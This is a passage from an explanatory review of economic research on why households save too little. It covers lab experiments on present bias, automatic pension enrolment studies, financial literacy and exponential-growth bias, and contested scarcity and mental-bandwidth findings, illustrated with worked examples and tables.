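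Some students got each drink immediately after the decision that earned it, while the others got it ten minutes later. Both groups faced the same saving problem, but only the first could satisfy their thirst at once by spending more. If present bias matters, the first group should overspend early and end up with less to drink in total.

They drank 179 ml on average, about a fifth less than the 226 ml for those who had to wait. They overspent in fewer periods (41% compared with 51%), but by much more when they did. Measured by the expected loss of drink from each decision, their mistakes were about twice as large.

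The difference in total drink is only just significant by a standard test (p = 0.047). The researchers also added 11 students to the initial 44, partly to check whether the result held up, and dropped three of the 55. Adding people after seeing a result makes borderline significance less convincing. But the difference is clearer in a rank-based test, and it remains significant after adjusting for how well each student did in the money lifetimes. The first taste of cola might also have made students want more, and this would have affected those who drank immediately sooner than the rest.

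To estimate β, Brown and colleagues first looked at the students who had to wait. None of their drinks were immediate, so β couldn't affect their choices. These students still behaved as if they discounted by about 10% a minute, which is implausible as a measure of patience, and Brown and colleagues attribute it mostly to poor decisions. Using this rate as a baseline for the students who drank immediately, Brown and colleagues found an average β of 0.62 if those students were sophisticated and 0.72 if naive. All but one of the 26 had an estimate below 1.

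These values are close to some of the field estimates, but the agreement could be a coincidence, because the "present" lasts a minute here and a year in the card-debt model. The comparison between the two groups is more informative than the value of β, since it shows that people saved less when the reward was immediate, even though both groups could do the calculation equally well. Both groups faced the same risk, so the comparison concerns only the level of saving.

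### The same pattern with no delay

When people choose between sums of money at different dates, they typically discount steeply over short delays and much less per month over long ones. Researchers call this pattern hyperbolic and often take it as a sign of present bias. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) tested whether the same pattern would appear with no delay at all.

In one online experiment, 500 people valued sums such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4% each time. The money was available immediately, so the right answer was 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60, however patient the person was. The same people also valued hypothetical delayed payments, with each month of delay matching one step of shrinking.

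People undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. Suppose a woman values $50 shrunk once at $45 and $50 shrunk 48 times at $15. The right answers are $48 and about $7. Her first answer implies a loss of 10% per step and her second a loss of 2.5%, so she seems to become more patient as the number of steps grows. With real delays, the yearly discount rate implied by people's answers fell 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. With shrinking, it fell 4.8 points for every 12 extra steps, or 86% as much.

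People who gave low values in one task also tended to do so in the other. For matching questions, the correlation was 0.34 after allowing for the length of the delay. Enke and colleagues point out that this is about as high as the correlation when people answer the same questions about delays several months apart. Patience can't affect the value of money paid at once, so the two tasks probably share a source of error. But this correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained, and it may partly reflect the lists of choices used in both tasks. Someone who tends to switch options near the middle of any list would make similar errors in both.

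Two further experiments support the explanation based on difficulty. In one, 645 people said how sure they were of their answers and answered some of the questions more than once. Among answers that people were sure of and gave consistently, the hyperbolic pattern was a tenth as strong as among the rest. In the other, 302 people saw amounts or dates written as arithmetic expressions, such as (4×8/2)+(8×9/2)−12 instead of $40, and had 25 seconds to choose. This made their choices more hyperbolic.

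These results fit Gabaix and Laibson's idea that a patient person can look impatient, but not their exact model, in which payoffs are harder to foresee the further away they are. The shrinking task had no distant payoffs, so the difficulty must have come from combining the numbers.

Enke and colleagues then fitted the beta-delta model to the shrinking task, as if the steps were months. They recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but estimated β at 0.85, which would normally count as strong evidence of present bias. Brown and colleagues had found something similar when they fitted the model to their money experiment, assuming that students had no present bias by the seventh lifetime and treating earlier overspending as if it came from β.

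| Task | Was any reward immediate? | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for money, first lifetime, learning alone | No | 0.42 |
| Saving for money, first lifetime, with others' records | No | 0.67 |
| Saving for money, fourth lifetime, learning alone | No | 0.78 |
| Valuing shrunken sums | All of them | 0.85 |
| Saving for cola, immediate drinks | Yes | 0.72 |

The saving estimates assume naivety. Only the estimate in the last row can reflect temptation, yet inexperienced students rewarded with money appear more present-biased than thirsty students rewarded with cola. A low β alone therefore doesn't show that someone has trouble with self-control.

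Researchers can avoid this error by repeating the choice with both payments delayed. Suppose someone chooses between $40 now and $46 in six months, and then between $40 in six months and $46 in a year. The gap is six months both times, so difficulty in judging six months should affect both choices about equally, but present bias affects only the first.

Enke and colleagues found that delaying both payments by four or six months lowered the implied yearly discount rate by about 3 to 4 percentage points. The effect was no larger for people who were unsure of their answers, and it was reversed in the shrinking task. The effect seems to reflect real present bias, but much less than the hyperbolic pattern would suggest.

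Most of the delayed payments were hypothetical, which may have made people careless. But another 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers, each valid for only a week, and the effect was about the same size. We still can't conclude that present bias is weak in general, since people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. The cola experiment avoids both problems, because people drank the reward on the spot and both groups had to do the same calculation.

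These results don't refute the β of 0.53 estimated from household debt, because that estimate doesn't come from choices between dated payments. But the estimate may partly reflect imprecise foresight.

Difficulty with long delays doesn't necessarily lower saving. The unsure participants were less patient than others over short delays but more patient over long ones. Someone like this might save too little for next month's repairs but plenty for retirement.

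### Do people save more when income is riskier?

Duffy and Orland (2025) tested the response to risk directly in *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings*. They recruited 150 students at the University of California, Irvine, each of whom went through 30 lifetimes of three periods. Income averaged 70 in every period, but it ranged from 35 to 105 for 100 of the students and from 60 to 80 for the other 50. Utility was logarithmic and there was no interest, as in the worked example in this report's first section.

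The students could always borrow in the first period. In half of their lifetimes they couldn't borrow in the second period, and they knew this in advance. A good planner would save slightly more in the first period of those lifetimes, because a low income in the second would hurt more.

The predicted effects in this table come from the saving functions that Duffy and Orland calculate for an optimal planner.

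| Effect on first-period saving | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier income, borrowing allowed later | about 3.8 | 7.2 |
| Riskier income, no borrowing later | about 4.5 | 7.5 |
| No borrowing later, riskier income | about 1 | −1.7 |
| No borrowing later, safer income | about 0.4 | −2.0 |

The students clearly saved more when their income was riskier. The increase was larger than the model predicts, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the predicted size. They didn't save more when they knew they would be unable to borrow. That is weak evidence against the theory, because the predicted effect is tiny and Duffy and Orland acknowledge that they would have needed far more students to detect it.

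They suggest that many students simply disliked debt. Students borrowed only 52% to 63% of the time when borrowing was the best plan, but saved 69% to 85% of the time when saving was. A ban on borrowing makes little difference to someone who wouldn't have borrowed anyway. In the second period, students saved significantly more than they should have in every version of the experiment.

In most versions, the best plan fitted the students' choices somewhat better than the rule used by the overtaxed agent described earlier, which plans on an average income of 70. So the students weren't just following that rule. But calculation still mattered, because students who did better on a test of four questions with tempting wrong answers also saved closer to the optimum in the first period, by about 3.5 units for each extra correct answer. Practice also reduced the size of students' mistakes, by 13%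 to 26% over 15 lifetimes.

Brown and colleagues' students began by saving too little, whereas Duffy and Orland's tended to save too much. The long lifetimes in Brown and colleagues' task called for a reserve of several times a period's income, while the short ones in Duffy and Orland's called for average first-period saving of about 5 at most, and often for borrowing. Duffy and Orland's students also adjusted too little to their circumstances. With the riskier income and no ban on borrowing, the best plan was to save about 64% of each extra unit of first-period income, but they saved only about 50%. People who aim for a middling amount in every situation will save too little when they need a lot and too much when they need little. This explanation would also fit the muted reactions to long delays that Enke and colleagues found, but none of these experiments tested it across tasks.

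A smaller experiment found both undersaving and a response to risk in the same people. Dhami, Hajimoladarvish and Georgalos (2023), in *Precautionary Savings, Loss Aversion, and Risk*, gave 79 students in the UK a sure income in one period and a risky one a month later. In 46% of choices, the students planned to spend less in the first period than they could expect to in the second, as someone with a precautionary motive would. In 18%, they planned to spend about the same in both periods, and in the other 36% they planned to spend more in the first, which Dhami and colleagues call "reckless undersaving". Present-biased students were less likely to make precautionary choices.

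The students saved more when their later income became riskier but kept the same average. Loss aversion, which means that losses hurt more than equal gains please, lowered the saving level. Dhami and colleagues' explanation is that cutting today's spending feels like a loss. But loss aversion also strengthened the response to risk, as present bias did in the earlier worked example. When the possible gain or loss rose from 500 to 2,000 units, loss-averse students increased their saving by 481 units more than the other students did.

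### From students to households

Students at Caltech are unusually good at this kind of problem, so Brown and colleagues treat their performance as an upper limit for ordinary consumers. Most people would probably make larger mistakes at first and take longer to correct them. Duffy and Orland defend using students on similar grounds, since a theory of optimal saving that fails even for quick learners is unlikely to work for others. The argument is weaker when students do well, because other people might not.

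Experiments with small stakes may exaggerate people's mistakes. In Duffy and Orland's experiment, poor first-period choices cost students between 2 and 17 cents per lifetime on average, and they earned 95% to 99% of the maximum for that period, so they had little reason to think harder. Households can lose far more by saving badly, but they also face a much more complicated problem and, unlike the students, have no screen that calculates the consequences of each choice.

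The experiments that pay in money are designed to exclude temptation, so they can't measure how much of real undersaving it causes. The cola experiment includes temptation, but over minutes rather than decades. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their results may apply better to short-term choices such as dieting than to saving for retirement.

Learning by repetition is also easier in a laboratory than in life, where people retire only once. They get more practice at managing a liquid buffer, which they may use up and rebuild many times. They can also learn about both retirement saving and buffers from other people. The students who saw others' records did well, but those records were complete and accurate. A household that sees some of its neighbours' spending but not their savings has much less to learn from.

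Brown and colleagues also told their students how uncertain their income would be, as did Duffy and Orland. Real households have to estimate their own chances of losing a job or facing a large bill. Brown and colleagues note that if people save well when they know the risks but badly in ordinary life, mistaken beliefs about income may explain the difference. A household with such beliefs could calculate perfectly and resist every temptation, but still have too little saved when it needs the money.

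## Inattention, defaults and limited financial literacy

Inattentive households don't use information that they have or could easily get. For example, a household may know that its main earner could lose their job but not think about this when deciding how much to spend. Inattention can remove a saver's response to risk, which present bias leaves intact.

### Overlooking the risk

In the worked example, tomorrow's income is either 50 or 150, and a patient saver who takes this into account saves 11.2. A saver who treats the income as its average, 100, saves nothing. She would also save nothing if the income were certain to be 100, so she doesn't respond to the risk at all.

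Noticing part of the risk helps less than one might expect. Suppose she has a vague sense that her income varies and imagines that it will be 75 or 125, which is half the true spread. Her best choice then satisfies

s² + 100s − 312.5 = 0

and she saves about 3.0. She notices half of the spread but does only about a quarter of the precautionary saving, because the motive grows roughly with the variance, which depends on the square of the spread.

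| Saver | Saves if tomorrow is certain | Saves if tomorrow is 50 or 150 | Response to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive and patient | 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Notices half the spread | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Overlooks the risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Present bias (β = 0.7) | −17.6 | −2.6 | 15.1 |

Reminding an inattentive saver that her income might fall would lead her to save more, but it would not have that effect on a saver with present bias, who has already taken the risk into account.

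Overlooking this risk does little harm. By the measure Winter and colleagues used for saving rules, saving 0 instead of 11.2 is as bad as losing 0.9% of her spending. If thinking about the risk takes more effort than that is worth, the saver may be right to ignore it. But the loss rises steeply with the size of the risk. If tomorrow's income were 10 or 190, she should save 30.9, and overlooking the risk would be as bad as losing about a fifth of her spending.

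Tutino's inattentive consumers save more because they know they have only a rough idea of their wealth, but the saver in the example doesn't realise that she has left anything out.

Researchers can rarely observe whether a household has thought about a risk, so most field evidence on inattention comes from decisions that people leave unmade, especially about workplace pensions.

### Automatic enrolment

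Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account that employees pay into from their wages. Employers often add a matching contribution, such as 50 cents for each dollar the employee contributes. Traditionally, employees had to sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs them up at a default contribution rate, and they can change the rate or opt out.

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan on 1 April 1998. It set their contributions at 3% of pay and put the money in a low-risk money market fund. People hired during the previous year could also join from that date, but they had to fill in a form or make a phone call. Both groups qualified for the company's match after a year of service and had the same choice of investments.

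Participation among new employees more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, and many of them kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund, a combination that very few earlier employees had chosen. But someone who had already worked out how much to save would make the same choice under either system, ignoring the small effort of filling in a form.

The default contribution rate of 3% of pay was too low to earn the full company match, which was half of an employee's contributions up to 6% of pay. After a year of service, someone earning $40,000 who stayed at 3% would contribute $1,200 a year and receive $600 from the company. At 6%, she would contribute $2,400 and receive $1,200. Automatic enrolment got more people into the plan, but many of them stayed at 3% and missed half of the match.

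Inattention could explain why people joined only when the company enrolled them and then left the settings alone. Procrastination could too, as in the earlier example of the automatic transfer. Madrian and Shea suggest a third possibility, that some employees took the default as advice from the company. These employees would have noticed the default and chosen to follow it.

### What remains after a few years

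The early studies mostly covered people who were still working for the same employer. They therefore overstate the effect of automatic enrolment, because American workers change jobs often and can take money out of a 401(k) when they leave.

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the effect at nine firms that introduced automatic policies between 2005 and 2011. Four introduced automatic enrolment alone. Two already had automatic enrolment and added auto-escalation, which raises an employee's contribution rate every year unless the employee opts out. Three introduced both together. It compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the changes with 55,937 hired in the year before.

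For each employee, they calculated how much retirement money was left after the job ended, assuming investment returns of 5% a year. They then converted this into the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same amount, so that people who stayed six months could be compared with people who stayed five years. Averaging these rates over everyone gives the long-run effect of the policy if workers repeat their behaviour in every later job and each new employer has the same kind of plan.

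The early studies extrapolated from contributions in the first year, which gives an average increase in saving of 2.6% of income. The full calculation gives 0.6%. Automatic enrolment alone raised saving by 0.6% of income, adding auto-escalation raised it by 0.2%, and introducing both raised it by 0.8%.

Part of the difference arises because people who aren't automatically enrolled catch up. Suppose one employee is automatically enrolled at 3% of a $40,000 salary and stays at that rate for two years, while another on the same salary signs up after a year and contributes 6%. The first is $1,200 ahead after one year, but by the end of the second year each has contributed $2,400. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) finds this pattern in data from more than 100 American plans and a panel of British workers. Automatic enrolment raises contributions after 12 months,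 but much of the gain has disappeared after 36 months.

Many employees also turn down auto-escalation. In a larger group of 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found that only 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third. Earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%, but mostly by counting employees as accepting if they hadn't opted out before the first increase was due.

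Leaving a job reduces the effect further. Some workers forfeit their employer's matching contributions if they leave before completing several years of service. Departing employees also took 42% of their balances in cash. Automatically enrolled employees were more likely to leave with small balances, which people tend to cash out. At the time, employers could close an account worth less than $1,000 and send the owner a cheque without asking, so some of this cashing out was also due to inattention. But someone who never thought about a larger account would have left the money in it. Withdrawals from larger accounts are easier to explain by present bias, which would lead people to accept a default and then spend the money once they could withdraw it.

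The sample covers only nine firms, which had young workforces and high turnover. Between 43% and 90% of employees left within five years. The result is therefore a poor guide to the exact effect elsewhere, although data from much larger groups of plans also show frequent withdrawals and forfeited matches. Auto-escalation may be more popular at other firms. When Choi and colleagues assumed the higher acceptance rates reported by Vanguard, a large plan administrator, the estimated effect of introducing both policies rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of income.

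Cashing out a retirement account after leaving a job isn't always a mistake. In *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College notes that a few thousand dollars may be welcome to someone between jobs. A household with no other liquid savings could use a small retirement account as a buffer, since the money becomes accessible when the job ends. The withdrawal counts as lost retirement saving, but it may have protected the household against the risk it had overlooked.

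### Where the extra contributions come from

A household that saves more in its pension can offset this by saving less or borrowing more elsewhere. The British government required all employers to introduce automatic pension enrolment, and effectively randomised the starting dates of about 160,000 small firms by using the last two digits of their payroll tax numbers. *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024) uses this to compare employees whose firms started earlier with those whose firms started later.

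In their revised results, Beshears and colleagues estimate that each month of enrolment added £33 to £39 to the average member's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, such as personal loans and overdrafts. Over the 41 months of the study, that comes to about £1,350 to £1,600 of pension savings and nearly £290 of debt. The debt offset about a fifth of the pension savings, but around half of what employees paid in themselves, since employers contributed much of the rest.

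Mortgage balances rose by £120 a month, but this doesn't mean people became poorer, because a mortgage also pays for a house. Loan defaults fell slightly, which is evidence against the idea that automatic enrolment pushed many people into financial trouble.

Some people may have kept spending as before because they didn't notice that their pay was lower, which would be another case of inattention. But Beshears and colleagues note that others may have chosen to spend some of their new pension wealth early, or needed to borrow to buy a home. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

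Choukhmane and Palmer (2025), in *The Effect of Increasing Retirement Saving on Consumption, Balance Sheets, and Welfare*, also had data on spending. They used records from a large British financial institution for 2018 and 2019, when the minimum total contribution rose from 2% of salary to 5% and then to 8%. For every £1 this took from monthly take-home pay, people cut spending by 34p on average and covered the rest through lower bank balances and higher credit card debt. Their total wealth would still have risen by more than 34p, because employer contributions and tax relief also went into the pension.

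This is close to the test that Fadlon and Laibson proposed, in which only passive people change their spending when the default changes. The 34p cut suggests that some people are passive. But the people who cut back most had little money in the bank and few other ways to cope with lower pay. People with plenty of savings hardly changed their spending over two years. Some of them may have decided that a bigger pension meant they needed less in the bank, as an optimiser would. Others may never have looked at their payslips. Both groups would spend as before while their bank balances fell, so we can't use the 34p to estimate the share of people who are passive.

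For people with savings, the reform mostly moved money from a liquid buffer into a pension they couldn't yet use. Liquid savings seem to have risen instead in Oregon, which requires employers without a retirement plan to enrol their workers in individual retirement accounts. In *How Do State "Auto-IRA" Policies Affect Household Balance Sheets?*, Bloomfield, Dao and colleagues (2026) find that workers likely to be covered had more money in both retirement and bank accounts, but also more credit card debt. They compared Oregon with states that hadn't yet adopted such a policy, which gives weaker evidence than the random starting dates in Britain.

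Although the average effects are modest, automatic enrolment has a larger effect on people who would otherwise save little. Choukhmane finds that it significantly reduces inequality in savings even after three years. In a draft of the same research, Choukhmane (2019) predicted that the policy would have a negligible effect on most people's lifetime wealth but would raise the retirement wealth of those with the lowest lifetime earnings.

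### How much inattention defaults reveal

Choukhmane estimates that each change to a contribution rate costs people the equivalent of only about $250, whereas some earlier studies concluded that opting in or out felt as bad as losing thousands of dollars. People would have to be paying very little attention to give up thousands of dollars in matching contributions to avoid filling in a form.

His estimate is lower because people lose less by waiting than the earlier studies assumed. They can contribute more later, as in the example of the two employees, and someone who may leave within a year or two might never get to keep the match. Ordinary hassle and a few hours of thought could account for a cost of $250, so the default can have a large effect on participation even if most people are only mildly inattentive.

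When employers with automatic enrolment raised the default rate, slightly fewer people took part. Choukhmane argues that this is consistent with people avoiding the trouble of changing their settings, and counts against anchoring, the tendency to be drawn towards the first number one sees. Suppose an employee would like to contribute 2%. A default of 3% is close enough, so she leaves it alone. A default of 10% is worth the trouble of changing, and once she is making a choice anyway, she may leave the plan. If she were anchored to the default, raising it would make her want to contribute more.

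Workers' behaviour in their next job also shows that default saving needn't become a habit. British workers whose previous employer had enrolled them were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the next employer's plan if they had to sign up themselves. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to a drop of about 25 points. Some of these workers might have assumed the new employer had enrolled them too.

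People may stick with a default because of the paperwork, the effort of finding the right rate or a reluctance to change it today. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) tried to separate these reasons by randomly assigning employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling employees by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% match would have. After further interventions, Blumenstock and colleagues attributed most of the effect to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different saving plans.

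Choukhmane and Palmer also find a large role for present bias. Some people in their data contributed to a pension while carrying credit card debt for six years. Their model can explain this behavior without present bias over a short period, but not over six years. They estimate that about half of the sample have present bias and don't foresee it.

The studies of defaults are therefore good evidence that many people don't actively choose how much to save, but weaker evidence about why. They also concern only the level of saving, and none compared people with riskier and safer incomes, so they don't show whether people who accept a default also ignore risk, as the saver in the worked example does.

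### Financial knowledge and compound growth

A saver who does pay attention may still lack the knowledge to choose well. Financial literacy is the ability to understand and use basic financial ideas. The best-known test, devised by the economists Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell, has three questions:

- If you put $100 in an account that pays 2% a year, will you have more than $102, exactly $102 or less than $102 after five years?
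- If the account pays 1% and prices rise by 2%, will you be able to buy more, the same or less with the money after a year?
- Is it true or false that one company's shares are usually safer than a fund that holds many companies' shares?

The answers are "more", "less" and "false". Someone can get the first question right without knowing how compound interest works, because the balance reaches $102 after one year and keeps growing.

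People tend to underestimate compound interest, a mistake called exponential-growth bias. Suppose someone invests $1,000 for 40 years at 5% a year. If she thinks of the return as $50 a year, she expects to end up with $3,000. But each year's interest also earns interest, so she will have $1,000 × 1.05⁴⁰, or about $7,040. The same mistake makes debt look cheaper than it is. If she owes $1,000 at 20% a year and pays nothing for five years, she might expect to owe $2,000, but she will owe $2,488.

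Exponential-growth bias makes saving look less rewarding, but it doesn't always make people save less. Suppose a patient person has 100 to divide between today and a retirement 40 years away, with no other income. Someone who understands compounding expects each unit saved to grow to 7.04, while someone with the bias expects 3.

| Relative risk aversion | Saves with the correct return (7.04) | Saves with the biased estimate (3) |
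|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 32.5 |

With a relative risk aversion of 3, the biased saver saves more because she thinks a small amount won't grow into enough to live on. A public pension has the opposite effect. If the saver with logarithmic utility will receive 100 in retirement, she saves 42.9 with the correct return and 33.3 with the biased estimate. The effect on borrowing is clearer, because someone who underestimates what a debt will cost has more reason to take it on.

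People who understand finance better tend to have more wealth, but this could be because wealthier people have more to gain from learning. Suppose learning about investments takes $250 worth of effort and then raises a person's return by one percentage point a year. Someone with $200,000 would gain $2,000 a year and recover the $250 in less than two months, while someone with $2,000 would gain $20 a year and need more than twelve years.

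Lusardi, Michaud and Mitchell built a model in which people with little to gain from financial knowledge rationally don't acquire it. Many poorer Americans could be in this position, because Social Security will provide so much of their retirement income. If they score badly on a financial literacy test, it may be because they have little to invest, and teaching them the answers might not change how much they save.

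Comparing people who took a finance course with those who didn't would have the same problem, since people who already want to save are more likely to sign up. Researchers can avoid this by choosing at random who is offered the course. They would also need to follow people's debts and other accounts for several years. Otherwise, they could overestimate the effect of education, as the early studies did for automatic enrolment.

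### Attention, information and calculation

Suppose four people face the same risky income of 50 or 150, and none of them saves anything. They need different kinds of help to save 11.2.

| Why she saves nothing | What would help |
|---|---|
| She hasn't thought about the risk | A reminder |
| She wrongly believes that her income will be 100 | Information about her job |
| She knows the risk but finds the problem too hard, so she plans on the average | More computation or a good adviser |
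| She has present bias, with a β of 0.75 | A commitment device, if she foresees her bias |

People who calculate perfectly can still hold mistaken beliefs because they lack information. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2017), in *The Impact of Biases in Survival Beliefs on Savings Behavior*, report that 50-year-old Americans underestimate their chance of living to 80 by about 15 percentage points on average. Someone who plans flawlessly from that underestimate could still save too little for old age, and calculating faster would not correct the error.

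More computation would reduce the part of the default effect that comes from the effort of comparing saving plans. It would also correct exponential-growth bias in someone who knows that interest compounds but can't work out the result. It would do less for someone who thinks of interest as a fixed sum each year, because she has no reason to suspect that her simpler calculation is wrong.

Attention is harder to classify, because noticing a risk also takes some computation. An agent with spare computing power could look for risks it had left out, but only if it directed some of that power to the search, and the inattentive saver doesn't know there is anything to find. If she enters an income of 100 and leaves out the risk, even a perfect calculator will still give an answer of 0.

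## Scarcity and mental bandwidth

An inattentive saver may overlook a risk because she is already short of money. In a 2013 book, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argued that a shortage of anything, whether money, time or food, draws people's attention to the immediate need and away from everything else, which they call tunneling. They argued that worrying about the need also uses up bandwidth, the mental capacity for reasoning and self-control.

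Suppose a woman has $40 to last until Friday. She knows to the cent what food and bus fares will cost. When her phone bill arrives, she takes out a payday loan, thinking about the bill but not the repayment. She also forgets that her car insurance is due next month. She isn't unusually impatient, and with $400 in the bank she would have planned for both the repayment and the insurance.

In this theory, low savings cause cognitive limits, whereas the explanations discussed so far treat low savings as the result of such limits or of preferences. If the theory is right, evidence that poorer people reason worse doesn't show that bad reasoning made them poor.

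### Games with rich and poor players

Most of the evidence for tunneling comes from a set of games that Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir published in 2012. They later repeated all of the games with much larger samples in *An exercise in self-replication*.

In one game, players shot blueberries at seven targets on each level. The researchers randomly made some players "rich", with 150 shots (15 per level), and others "poor", with 30 shots (3 per level). Players earned a point for each target they hit and 3 more for clearing a level. Some players could also borrow, but each extra shot on a level took two shots from their budget.

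| Result | Original (68 players) | Replication (974 players) |
|---|---|---|
| Points per shot without borrowing, poor and rich | 2.31 and 1.67 | 2.42 and 1.91 |
| Share of budget borrowed, poor and rich | 24% and 2% | 20% and 3% |
| Correlation between poor players' aiming time and borrowing | 0.34 | −0.01 |

Poor players also took longer to aim, and they scored worse when they could borrow than when they couldn't. The option to borrow made little difference to rich players. Shah and colleagues took this as evidence that poor players concentrated on the current level and neglected later ones. If so, the poor players who aimed most carefully should have borrowed the most. They did in the original game but not in the replication.

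A trivia game tested neglect in another way, by showing some players the next question in advance. In the original study, the preview helped rich players but not poor ones. In the replication, the difference was much smaller and no longer significant.

In a third game, poor players had fewer guesses at word puzzles and then did worse on a test of attention, suggesting that the puzzles had tired them more. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues failed to replicate this result in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018). It was one of eight findings, out of the 21 they tested, that did not replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate*. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with 997 people, the poor players did slightly better on the attention test than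 the rich players.

Nine of the 13 original results held up. Shah and colleagues still consider it well established that scarcity makes people focus more and borrow too much, but they say the evidence for neglect is weaker.

The rules of the blueberry game may explain even the results that held up, as tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan found in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (2026). Early shots on a level earned more because there were more targets to hit. The average score fell from 2.8 points on the first shot to 1.8 on the third and, for rich players, 0.7 on the fifteenth. If everyone scores 3 on the first shot, 2 on the second and 1 on each shot after that, a player who has to stop after three shots averages 2 points per shot, while one who takes six averages 1.5. When tho Pesch and colleagues compared only the first three shots on each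 level, poor players did no better than rich ones, despite aiming for longer.

The difference in borrowing has a similar explanation. Players could borrow only after using up their shots for a level. On 45% of levels, poor players ran out of shots with targets still standing, compared with 2% for rich players. In those cases, the poor borrowed 69% of the time and the rich borrowed every time.

Only 40% of the rich players had the chance to borrow, and they may not have been typical. Tho Pesch and colleagues therefore ran a new version in which everyone had ten chances to give up shots in return for insurance against losing points later. Eight of the policies were worth buying and two were not. If scarcity makes people neglect the future, the poor players should have bought fewer of the good policies. They bought 4.7 on average and the rich bought 4.9, which is practically the same. The poor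 were also less likely to buy the bad ones.

The poor players in the original game borrowed too much. Each borrowed shot used up two later ones, which would have earned about 5.6 points if taken as the first shots on two new levels. But rich players seem to have made the same mistake whenever they had the chance, so feeling poor probably didn't cause it.

These players weren't necessarily poor outside the game. The economist Glenn Harrison raised this objection in Science News' *Too little money, too much borrowing* when the original results came out. Experiments on bandwidth have come closer to real poverty.

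### A car repair and a harvest

In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to imagine financial problems, such as paying for a car repair. The repair cost $150 for some and $1,500 for others. While they considered the problem, the shoppers took a test of reasoning, in which they chose the missing piece of a pattern, and a test of cognitive control, in which they sometimes had to resist their first impulse.

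Shoppers with below-median incomes did about as well as richer shoppers when the repair was cheap, but much worse when it was expensive. The richer shoppers' scores hardly changed. The gap persisted when Mani and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct answer. It didn't appear when the same numbers were used in problems unrelated to money, so fear of large numbers can't explain it. Mani and colleagues compare the size of the effect to that of losing a full night's sleep.

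Collins, in *Scarcity*, reports that Wicherts and Scholten argued the result depended on dividing the shoppers into two income groups. This division treats a shopper just below the median as being as poor as the poorest person in the sample. If money worries lower people's scores, the effect should generally get stronger as income falls. Mani and colleagues recovered the effect by combining three of their experiments, but Collins thinks the need to combine them casts some doubt on the effect.

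Their other study has a stronger design because it compared the same people when they were poor and when they had money. It followed 464 sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India, who received most of their income once a year at harvest. In one test, the farmers saw digits such as "5 5 5" and had to say how many there were instead of reading out the digit.

| | Before harvest | After harvest |
|---|---|---|
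| Pawned belongings in the last 15 days | 78% | 4% |
| Had a loan outstanding | 99% | 13% |
| Reasoning test, correct answers out of 10 | 4.35 | 5.45 |
| Digit test, time taken | 146 seconds | 131 seconds |
| Digit test, errors | 5.93 | 5.16 |

The sugar mills staggered the harvest over several months, so Mani and colleagues could separate the harvest's effect from that of festivals or the weather. The results were almost the same for the 316 farmers who had already cut their cane by the first test but were still waiting for payment, so hard work and worry about the crop can't explain the difference. Another 100 farmers, who took the tests for the first time after the harvest, did about as well on reasoning and speed as those who had taken them before, but practice might account for some of the fall in errors.

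In a smaller study the year before, farmers spent about the same on food before and after the harvest. Their blood pressure, a sign of stress, was higher before the harvest, but controlling for stress did not change the result. Mani and colleagues believe preoccupation with money is the most likely cause.

The farmers' tests measured reasoning, not saving, so we don't know whether lower scores led anyone to save less. Undersaving may also have caused the shortage before harvest. Suppose a farmer receives 12,000 rupees to last a year. If he spends 1,000 a month, the money lasts until the next harvest, but if he spends 1,500, it runs out after eight months. Present bias or a short planning horizon could lead him to spend 1,500. His reasoning would then suffer because he had saved too little, although the poorer reasoning could cause further mistakes.

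### Reminders of poverty and real changes in cash

Many scarcity experiments try to make people feel poor for a few minutes, for example by asking them to remember a time when they lacked something. *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value* (O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues, 2021) reports online replications of 20 scarcity studies, selected from papers that cited the 2012 games study. Each replication had 2.5 times as many people as the original, and four of the 20 gave significant results.

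In three of those four studies, participants were made to think about a shortage of money and then asked to make a financial or consumer decision. One of the successful replications concerned how much people borrowed, according to FORRT's *Effects of Perceived Scarcity on Financial Decision Making*, part of a public record of replications. O'Donnell and colleagues found little sign that making people think about scarcity affects their thinking ability.

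Shah, Zhao, Mullainathan and Shafir disputed these conclusions in *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). They had already pointed out errors in the analysis of some of the replications. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues fixed these errors in *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review* (2022), and the results barely changed. They also withdrew one replication that had used different materials from the original, and noted that two of the 20 original effects had never been significant.

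*Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance of the poor* reports another large experiment, in which reading about scarcity did not generally impair attention. People in severe financial trouble may not have taken part, since they are unlikely to make time for an online experiment. Reading a few sentences on a screen also does not reproduce the experience of having pawned one's belongings.

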